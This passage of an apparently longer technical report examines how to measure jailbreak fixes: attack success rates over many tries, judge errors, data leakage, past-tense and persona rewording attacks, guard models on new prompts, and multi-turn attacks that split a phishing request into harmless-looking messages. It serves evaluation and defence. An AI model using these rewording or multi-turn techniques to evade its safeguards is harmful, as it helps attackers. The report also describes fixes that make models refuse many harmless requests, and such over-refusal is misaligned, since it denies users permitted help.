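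The average ASR on one try is not enough to calculate the ASR over several tries, because the formula needs the value of $p$ for each attack. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of five injected instructions on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The average ASR was 57% on one try and 80% within 25. If each attack had a 57% chance on every try, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25. Some must have had almost no chance, while others worked far more often than the average.

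Two fixes can therefore have the same ASR per try and leave different risks. If a fix leaves every request with a 1% chance of success per try, 63% of requests will succeed within 100 tries. If it instead leaves one request in a hundred completely open and closes all the others, only 1% will ever succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they varied how randomly a model chose its words. The average ASR on one try stayed near 20% at most settings, but more randomness gave more requests a small chance of success, so the ASR within 49 tries rose. It is safer to measure the ASR directly, over as many tries as a real attacker could make.

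### When nothing gets through

After a good fix, the developer may find that no attack succeeds. The true rate can still be above zero. If $n$ independent tries produce no successes, the upper 95% bound on the rate is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an attack fails in all 200 tries after a fix, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 1.5%. At that rate, 200 tries would produce no successes about one time in twenty, and an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 tries with no successes.

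Small samples also weaken the comparison. Suppose 4 of 200 tries succeeded before the fix and none of 200 succeeded after it. If the fix did nothing and the four successes fell at random between the two runs, all four would land in the earlier run about 6% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the fix worked, though the developer may say that it reduced the attack success rate to zero.

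The number of tries can also exaggerate how much the developer has tested. Two hundred tries might be ten prompts tried 20 times each. This is good evidence about those ten prompts, but for other prompts of the same kind the sample size is ten, and up to 26% of them could still work. None of these bounds applies to kinds of attack that weren't in the test.

### Averages over attack classes

An overall ASR is a weighted average:

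$$\mathrm{ASR}=\sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{ASR}_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of attacks that belong to class $c$, and $\mathrm{ASR}_c$ is the ASR for that class. The developer sets these shares in the test, but attackers set them in real use.

Suppose every attack class succeeds 40% of the time before a fix. The fix brings the known classes down to 2% but does nothing against an unseen class, one that wasn't used to build it. If a tenth of the test attacks are of the unseen class, the overall ASR after the fix is $0.9\times2\%+0.1\times40\%=5.8\%$, which looks like a sevenfold improvement. If four fifths are of the unseen class, the overall ASR is 32.4%, even though the system is the same. Attackers also have a good reason to move towards the unseen class, because the fix has made the known classes less likely to work.

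Real ASRs vary even more between attacks. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models, using the same harmful requests and the same judge, GPT-4o. The ASR on GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5%, but was 0% for six attacks and 94% for another.

Attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, had an average success rate of only 9.13%, and half of them never worked. But one attack, which made the model piece the request together in several steps, succeeded 82% of the time, and another, which presented the request as the analysis of a crime report, succeeded 51%. Without those two attacks, the average would have been about 5%, and the results would not have shown the model's worst weaknesses.

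The choice of attack classes can also change which system looks safer, and by how much. Fang and colleagues found that attacks in structured formats such as code had an average success rate of 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. They warn that a single "robustness score" can hide large pockets of vulnerability. These models are now old, and the study compared different models rather than one model before and after a fix, but the choice of classes affects both kinds of comparison in the same way.

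The correction is to report each class separately and to set each class's share of any overall figure before seeing the results. Small changes within one class still need care, because the success rate of a rebuilt attack typically differed from the published rate by 5.7 points. On average, the rebuilt attacks' rates were only 0.26 points higher, because errors in both directions cancelled out.

Averages over different harms have the same problem. One of CAISI's five injected instructions was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to steal and delete the user's files and then demand a ransom. The ransom attack succeeded less often than the 57% average, but it would do far more damage than the email. A fix that stopped only the email would lower the average without reducing the risk of the ransom attack.

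### Variants in both the tuning and test data

Suppose the bank has 50 jailbreak templates and 20 variants of each. It puts a random fifth of the 1,000 prompts aside for testing and uses the rest to tune a filter. A test prompt is new to the filter, in the sense that no variant of its template was in the tuning data, only if all 19 other variants also ended up in the test set. If there are $m$ variants of each template and a share $q$ of all prompts goes to the test set, the chance of this is roughly

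$$q^{\,m-1}$$

This practically never happens with 20 variants, and with five it happens to about one test prompt in 600. The bank has mostly tested whether the filter recognises templates from its tuning data, although it believes it has tested the filter on unseen attacks. This is called leakage. If the filter stops 98% of prompts from familiar templates and 60% of those from new ones, the random split gives an ASR of about 2%, but the ASR for new templates is 40%.

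The bank can prevent leakage between variants by putting all variants of a template on the same side of the split. It has to split by attack class to learn about new strategies. With six classes, it could build the fix six times, leaving out a different class each time, and report the ASR for the class it left out. Sangfor's records from its successive fixes are close to such a test, and they were much less encouraging than its results on new attacks of a class it had already fixed.

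A developer also needs some held-out classes that stay private. Once someone adjusts the fix in response to test results, the test set becomes part of the tuning data. Suppose a filter has a true ASR of 10% and the developer tries 20 changes, none of which has any effect. If each version is tested on 200 new attempts, the lowest ASR among the 20 will typically be about 6%. A developer who keeps that version and reports its score would be reporting a 40% reduction that is due to chance. A final test on attacks that nobody used to choose between versions would show that the ASR was still about 10%.

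### The same problem in software repair

People who repair ordinary software also tend to test a patch with the attack that led to it. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) call this the "oracle-reuse problem", in which the same evidence is used to guide the repair and then to judge whether it worked.

One example comes from a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could place files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the library's developers added a check that stopped the reported attack. But the check compared folder names letter by letter, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began with the same letters. The developers fixed this flaw more than nine years later.

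Iranmanesh and colleagues measured how common such gaps are, using 101 known vulnerabilities. One AI agent wrote an exploit, a second agent patched the program until the exploit failed, and the first agent then attacked the patched program. In 41 of the 101 runs, it found another exploit that worked. The researchers treat this 41% as an upper bound, because they didn't check automatically that each new exploit differed in substance from the old one.

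Repeating the cycle did not quickly eliminate bypasses. Of the 41 programs that were attacked a second time, 37% had another bypass. Later rounds also found bypasses about half the time, though in very few programs.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the final patches on exploits that people had written separately and that the agents never saw. Patches made in a single pass blocked an average of 78.1% of the held-out exploits that the official fix blocks, and patches made by repeated attack and repair blocked 84.7%. The repeated cycle helped, but the held-out test was still needed because it showed that the patches missed about 15% of these exploits on average.

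They also recorded whether each exploit worked, was blocked by the program, or gave an inconclusive result. A timeout or a failed build counted as inconclusive and did not count in the patch's favour. Chatbot tests need the same rule, because otherwise an attack that fails due to a network error would make the guardrail look better.

The comparison with software is limited. Iranmanesh and colleagues could run an exploit and observe whether it had the forbidden effect, but for most jailbreaks, a person or a program has to read the answer and judge whether the attack succeeded.

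### Mistakes by the judge

Let $\alpha$ be the true ASR. The judge counts a share $\mathrm{TPR}$ of the harmful answers as harmful, and wrongly counts a share $\mathrm{FPR}$ of the harmless ones as harmful too. For one try per request, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured ASR will on average be

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. For the second system, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives a measured ASR of 60%. A fix that changed only the style of a system's answers could therefore appear to cut the ASR from 60% to 46%.

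Solving for $\alpha$ gives the correction:

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

To estimate the two error rates for the old and new systems, the developer needs people to label a sample of answers from each.

Judge errors can also make a fix look less effective than it is. Suppose a fix cuts the true ASR from 40% to 2%, and the judge correctly flags 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The measured ASR falls from 42% to 11.6%, so a twentyfold reduction looks less than fourfold.

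False alarms distort the attack success rate much more when each attack is tried repeatedly. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one of 100. An attack usually counts as successful if any one try succeeds, so a system that never gives a harmful answer could have an attack success rate of 63%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found high error rates among automated judges. The study began with answers that one such judge had marked as harmful, from four models under five kinds of attack. People read 6,642 of these answers and rated only 1,437, about 22%, as harmful. Four other automated judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of the answers.

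This probably makes the judges look less accurate than they are across all answers, because the sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had recognised as safe. But a measured ASR counts only answers that a judge has marked as harmful, so mistakes about those answers matter most.

The study corrects an attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack from the highest ASR to the lowest. That attack sends many slightly altered copies of each request, up to 10,000 in this study, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag an answer as harmful.

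A before-and-after comparison needs a new estimate of the judge's precision on the fixed system, because false alarms make up more of what the judge flags as harmful answers become rarer. In the example where the true ASR falls from 40% to 2%, precision falls from 86% to 16%. If the developer multiplied the new measured ASR of 11.6% by the old precision, they would get 10%, five times the true rate.

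Adding more judges may not help much, because for some requests the judges in the study agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. One judge was right on only 17% of the answers that the other three all got wrong. In the study, results became more reliable when evaluators collected several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

All of these corrections become harder when a fix changes the form of the answers. The circuit-breaker defence, for example, trains a model to produce meaningless text when it starts to generate something harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that judges may do even worse on such text, though the study did not test any defences. Chouldechova and colleagues mention an older model, Claude 2.1, whose distinctive safe replies judges often mistook for harmful answers. Replacement answers could be misjudged in a similar way. For example, a judge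 that only looks for refusal phrases might count Opus 4.8's safe reply to a blocked Fable 5 request as a successful attack.

Some requests used to test guardrails are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. If a fix makes the model refuse requests like these, the attack success rate falls, and the developer may count over-refusal as an improvement in safety.

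### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies in Britain and the United States have published voluntary guidance on testing safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends a process with five steps. In UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer should:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
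2. Describe the planned safeguards, including any that are meant to keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence from sources such as red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and have third parties either gather some of it or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

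Under this process, a lower ASR on known attacks is one piece of evidence among several, and no acceptable ASR is specified. UK AISI later worked on an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. In that work, it looked for safeguard measurements that developers could set thresholds on for a given level of risk. These thresholds would tie test results to the decision to release a model.

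*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, is more specific about who should do the attacking. It recommends red teams that are independent of the developer, have the expertise to succeed, and know at least as much about the system as a real attacker would. If the red team has less time or money than real attackers, the developer should consider making its task easier to compensate. The draft also recommends a clear measure of success and suggests testing the model both with and without its safeguards.

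The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft suggests that developers who add safeguards in response to a risk repeat the red-teaming with those safeguards in place. This goes beyond rerunning the old attacks, since a red team can look for new ones. The draft also suggests leaving a margin of safety, partly because attackers keep learning how to get around safeguards after release.

In a test by CAISI, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was much more robust to known attacks than its predecessor. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks specifically for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that they had not used to develop it. CAISI concludes that evaluators should adapt their attacks to each new system, look at results for individual tasks, and allow several tries where real attackers would have them.

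Fixed tests remain useful because they are cheap and easy to repeat. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), CAISI invited comments on draft guidance about how to choose, run and report such tests, and acknowledged that these tests cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

### What a before-and-after report should state

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should be open about both the risks of a model without safeguards and how well the safeguards work. For a single fix, a useful report would include at least the following:

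- the versions of the system before and after the fix, and the dates of the tests
- where the attacks came from, and whether they entered the test because they had already worked
- the ASR of both versions on the same attacks, from runs made side by side
- the number of tries per request, with the ASR for one try and for the full number
- the number of different requests and attacks, and a 95% range for each ASR
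- the ASR for each attack class, including at least one class that the developer did not use to build, tune or choose the fix
- the judge, its error rates on answers from each version as checked by people, and the number of inconclusive runs
- the share of harmless requests that each version refused
- who looked for new attacks on the fixed version, how much time and access they had, and what they found

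## New phrasings of a blocked request

Rephrasing a blocked request should make little difference to a guardrail that has learned to recognise what a request is for, but a small change can be enough to get past one that has learned how the attacks in its training data were phrased. Training on known attacks often rewards both kinds of learning equally.

### Why a fix can attach to wording

Suppose the bank trains a filter on 1,000 phishing requests, all framed as scenes from a novel, and 1,000 ordinary customer questions, none of which mentions a novel. The examples fill only two of four possible cells:

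| | Framed as a novel | No novel |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a phishing email | 1,000 examples to block | none |
| Asks for something harmless | none | 1,000 examples to allow |

A filter that blocks phishing and a filter that blocks novels would both classify all 2,000 examples correctly. Their results would differ only for the empty cells, which represent phishing requests without the novel and harmless questions about a novel.

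The same thing happens with weaker clues. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, usually the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. If a filter could see only one feature $Z$ of each text, the lowest average loss it could reach would be

$$H(Y\mid Z)=H(Y)-I(Y;Z)$$

Here $Y$ is the label and $H(Y)$ is the loss of a filter that uses only the overall frequency of attacks. The last term, the mutual information, is above zero whenever the feature's frequency differs between attacks and harmless texts. For example, when attacks and harmless texts are equally common, a phrase that appears in 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless texts cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.33 on its own, even if it has nothing to do with harm. The phrase would add nothing to a filter that already recognised intent perfectly, but no filter can do that at the start of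 training.

Real training data can contain wording that predicts the label. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the data behind WildGuard, a guard model that checks answers as well as prompts. The data included 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. Each label is reasonable, but together they make refusal wording a perfect sign of a harmless answer. WildGuard scored 37.7% on the study's measure of sensitivity to refusal wording, compared with 0.7% for control wording.

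Refusal training can also teach a model to refuse partly because of harmless wording, such as mentions of cabinets or offices, or ways of asking for help. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 3 model that had lost its safeguards and retrained it to refuse harmful requests. They then had GPT-4o remove the harm from those requests and keep everything else. For example, a request about stealing papers from a locked office cabinet became one about retrieving them lawfully. The model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions before the training and 71% afterwards, even though the training had also included ordinary harmless requests. As GPT-4o moved the wording further from the original, the refusal rate fell to 45%.

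One remedy is to train the model with the harmless versions as examples of requests to answer. Sangfor's wrapped harmless samples serve this purpose. When Xue and colleagues used the harmless versions this way, the model refused far fewer harmless requests. But the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests was 8.0%, compared with 1.4% when the harmless examples came from a general collection. Some of the original training's apparent protection may have come from the harmless wording.

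Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found the same weakness in detectors that use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained each detector on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The detectors correctly labelled over 98% of new prompts from the same collections, but caught only between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which was not used in training.

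Further tests pointed to wording as the cause. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar collections, so a detector could score well on them without recognising harm. Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful content of prompts with something innocent but kept the grammar, for example by turning a question about bombs into one about bread. The detectors still labelled 63% to 92% of these prompts harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the innocent prompts, the detectors labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly in the reported combinations.

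These detectors learned from very narrow data, so they probably show the problem at its worst. Peng and colleagues trained their filter on varied copies, which gave it much more to learn from, and it stopped most variants of the strategies it had seen. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) separated the harmfulness of requests from their alarming wording and found that refusal in small models depended mainly on harmfulness. But adding one word to an otherwise unchanged request can still shift a model towards or away from refusing, according to *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026).

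A rewording can also work in more than one way. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for separate signs of harm and refusal inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models. They averaged the activations for 300 harmful prompts and for 300 harmless ones, and took the difference as a direction:

$$v=\frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

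At the last word of the request, this direction indicates whether the model has detected harm, and just before the answer begins, it indicates whether the model is about to refuse. The researchers checked how strongly successful jailbreaks activated the direction at each point. Persona framing left the harm signal in place but suppressed the refusal signal. Rewording by another language model did the opposite, and requests hidden in computer code suppressed both.

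A fix that makes a model refuse whenever it detects harm could therefore stop a persona prompt and still miss a reworded one. The explanation is incomplete, since the reworded prompts succeeded even though the refusal signal was active. The harm signal returned strongly while the model was answering the persona and reworded prompts, which is a reason to check answers as well as requests. Chua and colleagues trained the models so that both signals rise together, in the request and in the answer. This cut the average attack success rate across four attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in each model.

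### Requests in the past tense

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described mismatched generalisation in 2023, with examples such as ciphers and rare languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) showed that a model could fail in the same way on plain English.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each into a question about how people did the same thing in the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 judged that any attempt had worked. They repeated the experiment with questions about the future.

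| Model | ASR, direct request | ASR, future tense | ASR, past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 39% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% |

Some of the rise could come from the 20 tries, but a single past-tense attempt per request already succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. The choice of judge matters more. With Llama 3 70B, a stricter judge, the past-tense attack success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2. The attack clearly worked under both judges, but R2D2 had the higher rate under the first and GPT-4o under the second.

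R2D2's developers had trained it against GCG, a program that searches for optimised strings, but that training did not protect it against a change of tense. However, R2D2 also answered 23% of the direct requests, so it was already weakly guarded, and the experiment did not include a version of R2D2 without the GCG training for comparison.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried GCG strings that other researchers had optimised on an older open model. According to the Llama 3 judge, these strings succeeded for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o, while past-tense requests succeeded for 47% and 65%. GPT-4o thus resisted the known attack but not the new one. A developer who tested only the GCG strings would have concluded that the weakness was almost completely repaired. However, OpenAI may not have repaired this weakness in particular, since strings optimised on one model may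 transfer badly to a later one.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that rewording harmful requests in the past tense works because refusal training contained few such examples. They note that refusals learned in English often carry over to other languages, perhaps because models represent the same idea similarly in each language, whereas past and present need different representations. Rewording requests in the future tense may have worked less well because training data contains more requests about future or hypothetical acts, or because models treat questions about history as more innocent. The attack was also less successful for harassment and sexual content than for hacking and fraud. The researchers suggest that requests for harassment and sexual content contain more telltale words, which remain after a change of tense.

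Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, found some direct evidence that tense itself plays a part. They looked for attention heads (components that move information between words) that were active in successful past-tense attacks but not in failed ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy using the output of just one of these heads. Switching the heads off lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13 points across four models, while switching off random heads lowered it by one or two. Most of the attacks still worked, so these heads explain only part of the failure.

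Filters separate from the model can also miss requests reworded in the past tense. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, input filters blocked an average of 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The attack success rate for past-tense requests was 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, although many of the answers were less specific and so less useful to an attacker.

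These models are now old, but the technique still works. *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) combined past-tense rewording with adaptive escalation and reached success rates of 83%, 67% and 100% on three image generators.

### Fixing the past tense

The obvious fix is to add past-tense examples to the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this for GPT-3.5 Turbo with 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same short refusal. They kept the other 50 requests for testing. To limit over-refusal, they also included ordinary conversations, ranging from about 900 to about 19,000 across the training mixes. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

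| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair also worked on requests that the model had not seen in training. The attack success rate (ASR) on 50 test requests fell from 74% to 0%. With so few requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, but the fall is far too large to be chance. However, the mix that first brought the ASR to zero also made the model refuse 22 of 100 harmless requests. The lightest mix added only three refusals, but about a quarter of the attacks still worked.

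The test requests were new, but they used the same past-tense rewording that the fix targeted. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report results for the fixed models only on direct and past-tense requests. They did not test those models on future-tense requests, which had succeeded 25% of the time on the original model. The experiment therefore shows that developers can close this gap once they know about it, but not whether closing it helps with other rewordings.

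The over-refusal figures suggest that the model had learned something broader than refusing questions about the past, since the harmless test requests were presumably in ordinary wording. It had apparently become more cautious about whole topics. That caution might also have stopped some other rewordings of harmful requests, but the bank could get the same effect by making its assistant refuse anything that mentions passwords, including harmless questions.

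Park and colleagues repeated the repair on four open models. Each cell below gives the past-tense ASR followed by the over-refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models are especially likely to refuse. The over-refusal rates are therefore not comparable with those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Model | Before | 5% refusals | 30% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% / 29% | 21% / 51% | 3% / 80% |
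| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% / 13% | 47% / 39% | 0% / 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% / 71% | 0% / 89% | 0% / 95% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% / 44% | 21% / 58% | 8% / 92% |

The mix that completely stopped the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo barely helped Qwen, so a mix that works for one model may need retuning for another. The heavier mix completely stopped the attack on Qwen, but only by making the model refuse nearly every difficult harmless request.

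Park and colleagues then tried a more targeted repair. They adjusted the output of the tense-related heads so that the model refused past-tense attacks, fine-tuned the model on refusals with that adjustment in place, and then removed the adjustment. The past-tense ASR of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 42% to 8%. They also tested the repaired model on two other attacks, a kind of test the earlier study lacked. The ASR fell from 15% to 1% for optimised strings and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak, another published jailbreak.

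This is some evidence that a narrow fix can help more widely. But the model's over-refusal rate also rose from 29% to 67%, so at least part of the improvement probably came from refusing more requests in general. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have compared models that refuse the same share of harmless requests, as Peng and colleagues did when they set their filter's threshold.

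### Guard models on new prompts

Developers of guard models usually report results on public collections of attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared such results with performance on new prompts. The study tested ten guards that anyone can download, from companies including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones.

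Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that guards may score highly on public prompts because they overfit, or even because the test prompts were in their training data, and recommends ranking guards by how well they generalise.

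The accuracy figures can't directly support that conclusion, because the two sets have different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that allows almost everything would classify most harmless prompts correctly, which would raise its accuracy much more on the public set. Its accuracy would therefore be lower on the new set even if it caught the same share of attacks in both.

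Young also gives each guard's overall accuracy on harmful prompts, so we can estimate how many attacks it caught in each set. The estimates are ranges because Young gives no separate results for the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
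| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard caught about a fifth of the attacks in both the public set and the new one. Its accuracy fell by 26 points almost entirely because of the harmless prompts missing from the new set. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, however, caught far fewer of the new attacks. Granite's accuracy fell little because it was already low. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in either set and misclassified about a third of the harmless ones. It isn't clear that a bank should prefer it, even on the new prompts.

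The rows of the study's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445. The stated totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts reproduce the published accuracies, so the error is probably in one of the rows for harmless prompts and not in the results.

A more serious problem for the overfitting explanation is that the new prompts differ from the public ones in kind as well as age. Many of the public prompts are well-known jailbreaks or openly harmful requests. Most of the new ones use a professional or academic pretext, and some are hardly attacks at all. One asks for a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family, and another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. A guard may be right to allow the question about chemicals. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied the same standard.

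Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour attack styles expected to succeed, and that the results cannot prove contamination of the training data. The margin of error on the new set is about 8 points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's fall. The fall is good evidence that a high score on public attacks is a poor predictor of how a guard handles requests with a professional pretext. Testing whether a guard had memorised public prompts would require new prompts in the same styles, while isolating the effect of wording would require rephrasing the public prompts without changing the requests.

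### Defences that assume strange-looking attacks

Some defences depend on wording by design, because they look for features of optimised strings, which are often meaningless, easy to damage and separate from the request they accompany. A role-play scenario or a fictional pretext has none of these features. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested such defences against attacks that work through their meaning.

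The audit covered six defences on six open models and produced 13,800 records. Before inspecting the results, Pratap and colleagues identified the property an attack must have for each defence to work, and wrote down what the results should look like if the attacks lacked it. Five of the defences faced the same 100 single prompts, mostly from public sources. With no defence, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 13.3%.

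| Defence | What it does | What it needs from the attack | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | A few changed characters break it | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and filters what remains | The harmful request comes first, followed by a short string | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the text, has the model fill the gaps, and votes over seven copies | Filling the gaps removes it | 10.7% |
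| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven times and votes | A rewrite with the same meaning breaks it | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filtering | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | Its text is improbable | 11.5% |

SmoothLLM comes with a mathematical guarantee, which also shows why it should fail here. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the random changes break the attack in one copy. With $N$ copies, the chance that the vote stops the attack is

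$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If $\alpha$, the chance that the defence works on one copy, is 80%, voting over ten copies raises the chance of stopping the attack to 99.4%. If $\alpha$ is 5%, voting lowers it to less than 0.01%. Voting therefore helps only when the defence usually works on a single copy. Swapping a few letters can ruin an optimised string, but a language model can still follow a story with typing errors.

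Erase-and-Check is guaranteed to detect a harmful request with a short string attached at least as well as its filter detects the request alone, because one of the deletions leaves exactly that request. When the whole prompt is a role-play scenario, deleting text from the end never leaves a plain harmful request for the filter to detect. As predicted, the attack success rate was the same whether the defence could delete 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

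The two defences that restore or rewrite the prompt have a related problem. They try to preserve its meaning, and here the meaning is the attack. Perplexity filtering fails for a simpler reason. Perplexity measures how improbable a text of $n$ words or word pieces is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The perplexity detector flags text that is hard for a language model to predict. About 90% of GCG strings, which are attack strings generated by an optimisation algorithm, have a perplexity above 1,000, but fluent English has no higher perplexity when its purpose is harmful. The detector flagged none of 3,000 records, which is consistent with its inventors' warning about attacks written by people.

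That filter also gives a rough idea of how noisy the audit is. It never fired, so it should have left the ASR unchanged, but the average fell from 13.3% to 11.5%, and Phi-4's fell from 24% to 11%. Pratap and colleagues emphasise that SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's ASR from 24% to 38%, and argue that a defence can make a model less safe. The increase passes a conventional significance test, but it may well be due to chance, because it is about as large as the change under the inactive filter and is the largest increase among 30 comparisons. Self-Denoised Smoothing on IBM's Granite 4.1 is a stronger exception to the general failure, with the ASR falling from 56% to 28%.

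The averages are also weak evidence, because a defence could improve results on only two of the six models, Phi-4 and Granite. The other four refused all 100 prompts without any defence. Most of the prompts had already circulated in public, and the developers of those four models may have trained against similar ones. Llama Guard 3 8B classified the answers, and people checked a subset. In Young's study, the same guard missed most harmful prompts. It may be better at classifying answers, but if it missed many harmful ones here too, the true attack success rates would be higher throughout.

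The sixth defence monitors a conversation and adds up signs of harm across turns. Pratap and colleagues predicted that it would fail if an attacker split a request into messages that each looked harmless. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of the 2,526 conversations in which the attack succeeded, and in 15% of those in which it failed. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 single prompts, but the attack succeeded in 75.7% of its conversations. The audit did not include the same conversations without the monitor, so it cannot show whether the monitor prevented any attacks.

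## Attacks spread over several turns

An attacker can spread a harmful request over a conversation so that no single message contains anything forbidden. A guardrail that checks messages one at a time may then miss the attack, even if its developer has updated it to block every known single-message attack.

### Why each message can look harmless

Suppose the bank's filter blocks anything that scores 0.70 or more. A user who wants a phishing email starts with ordinary questions about the bank's notices, has the assistant draft a notice, and then asks for small changes. The invented numbers below show how four kinds of filter might score this exchange.

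| Turn | The message, taken alone | Message only | Answer only | Conversation so far | Conversation and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A general question | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | A question about style | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | A request for a sample notice | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 4 | A change of tone | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
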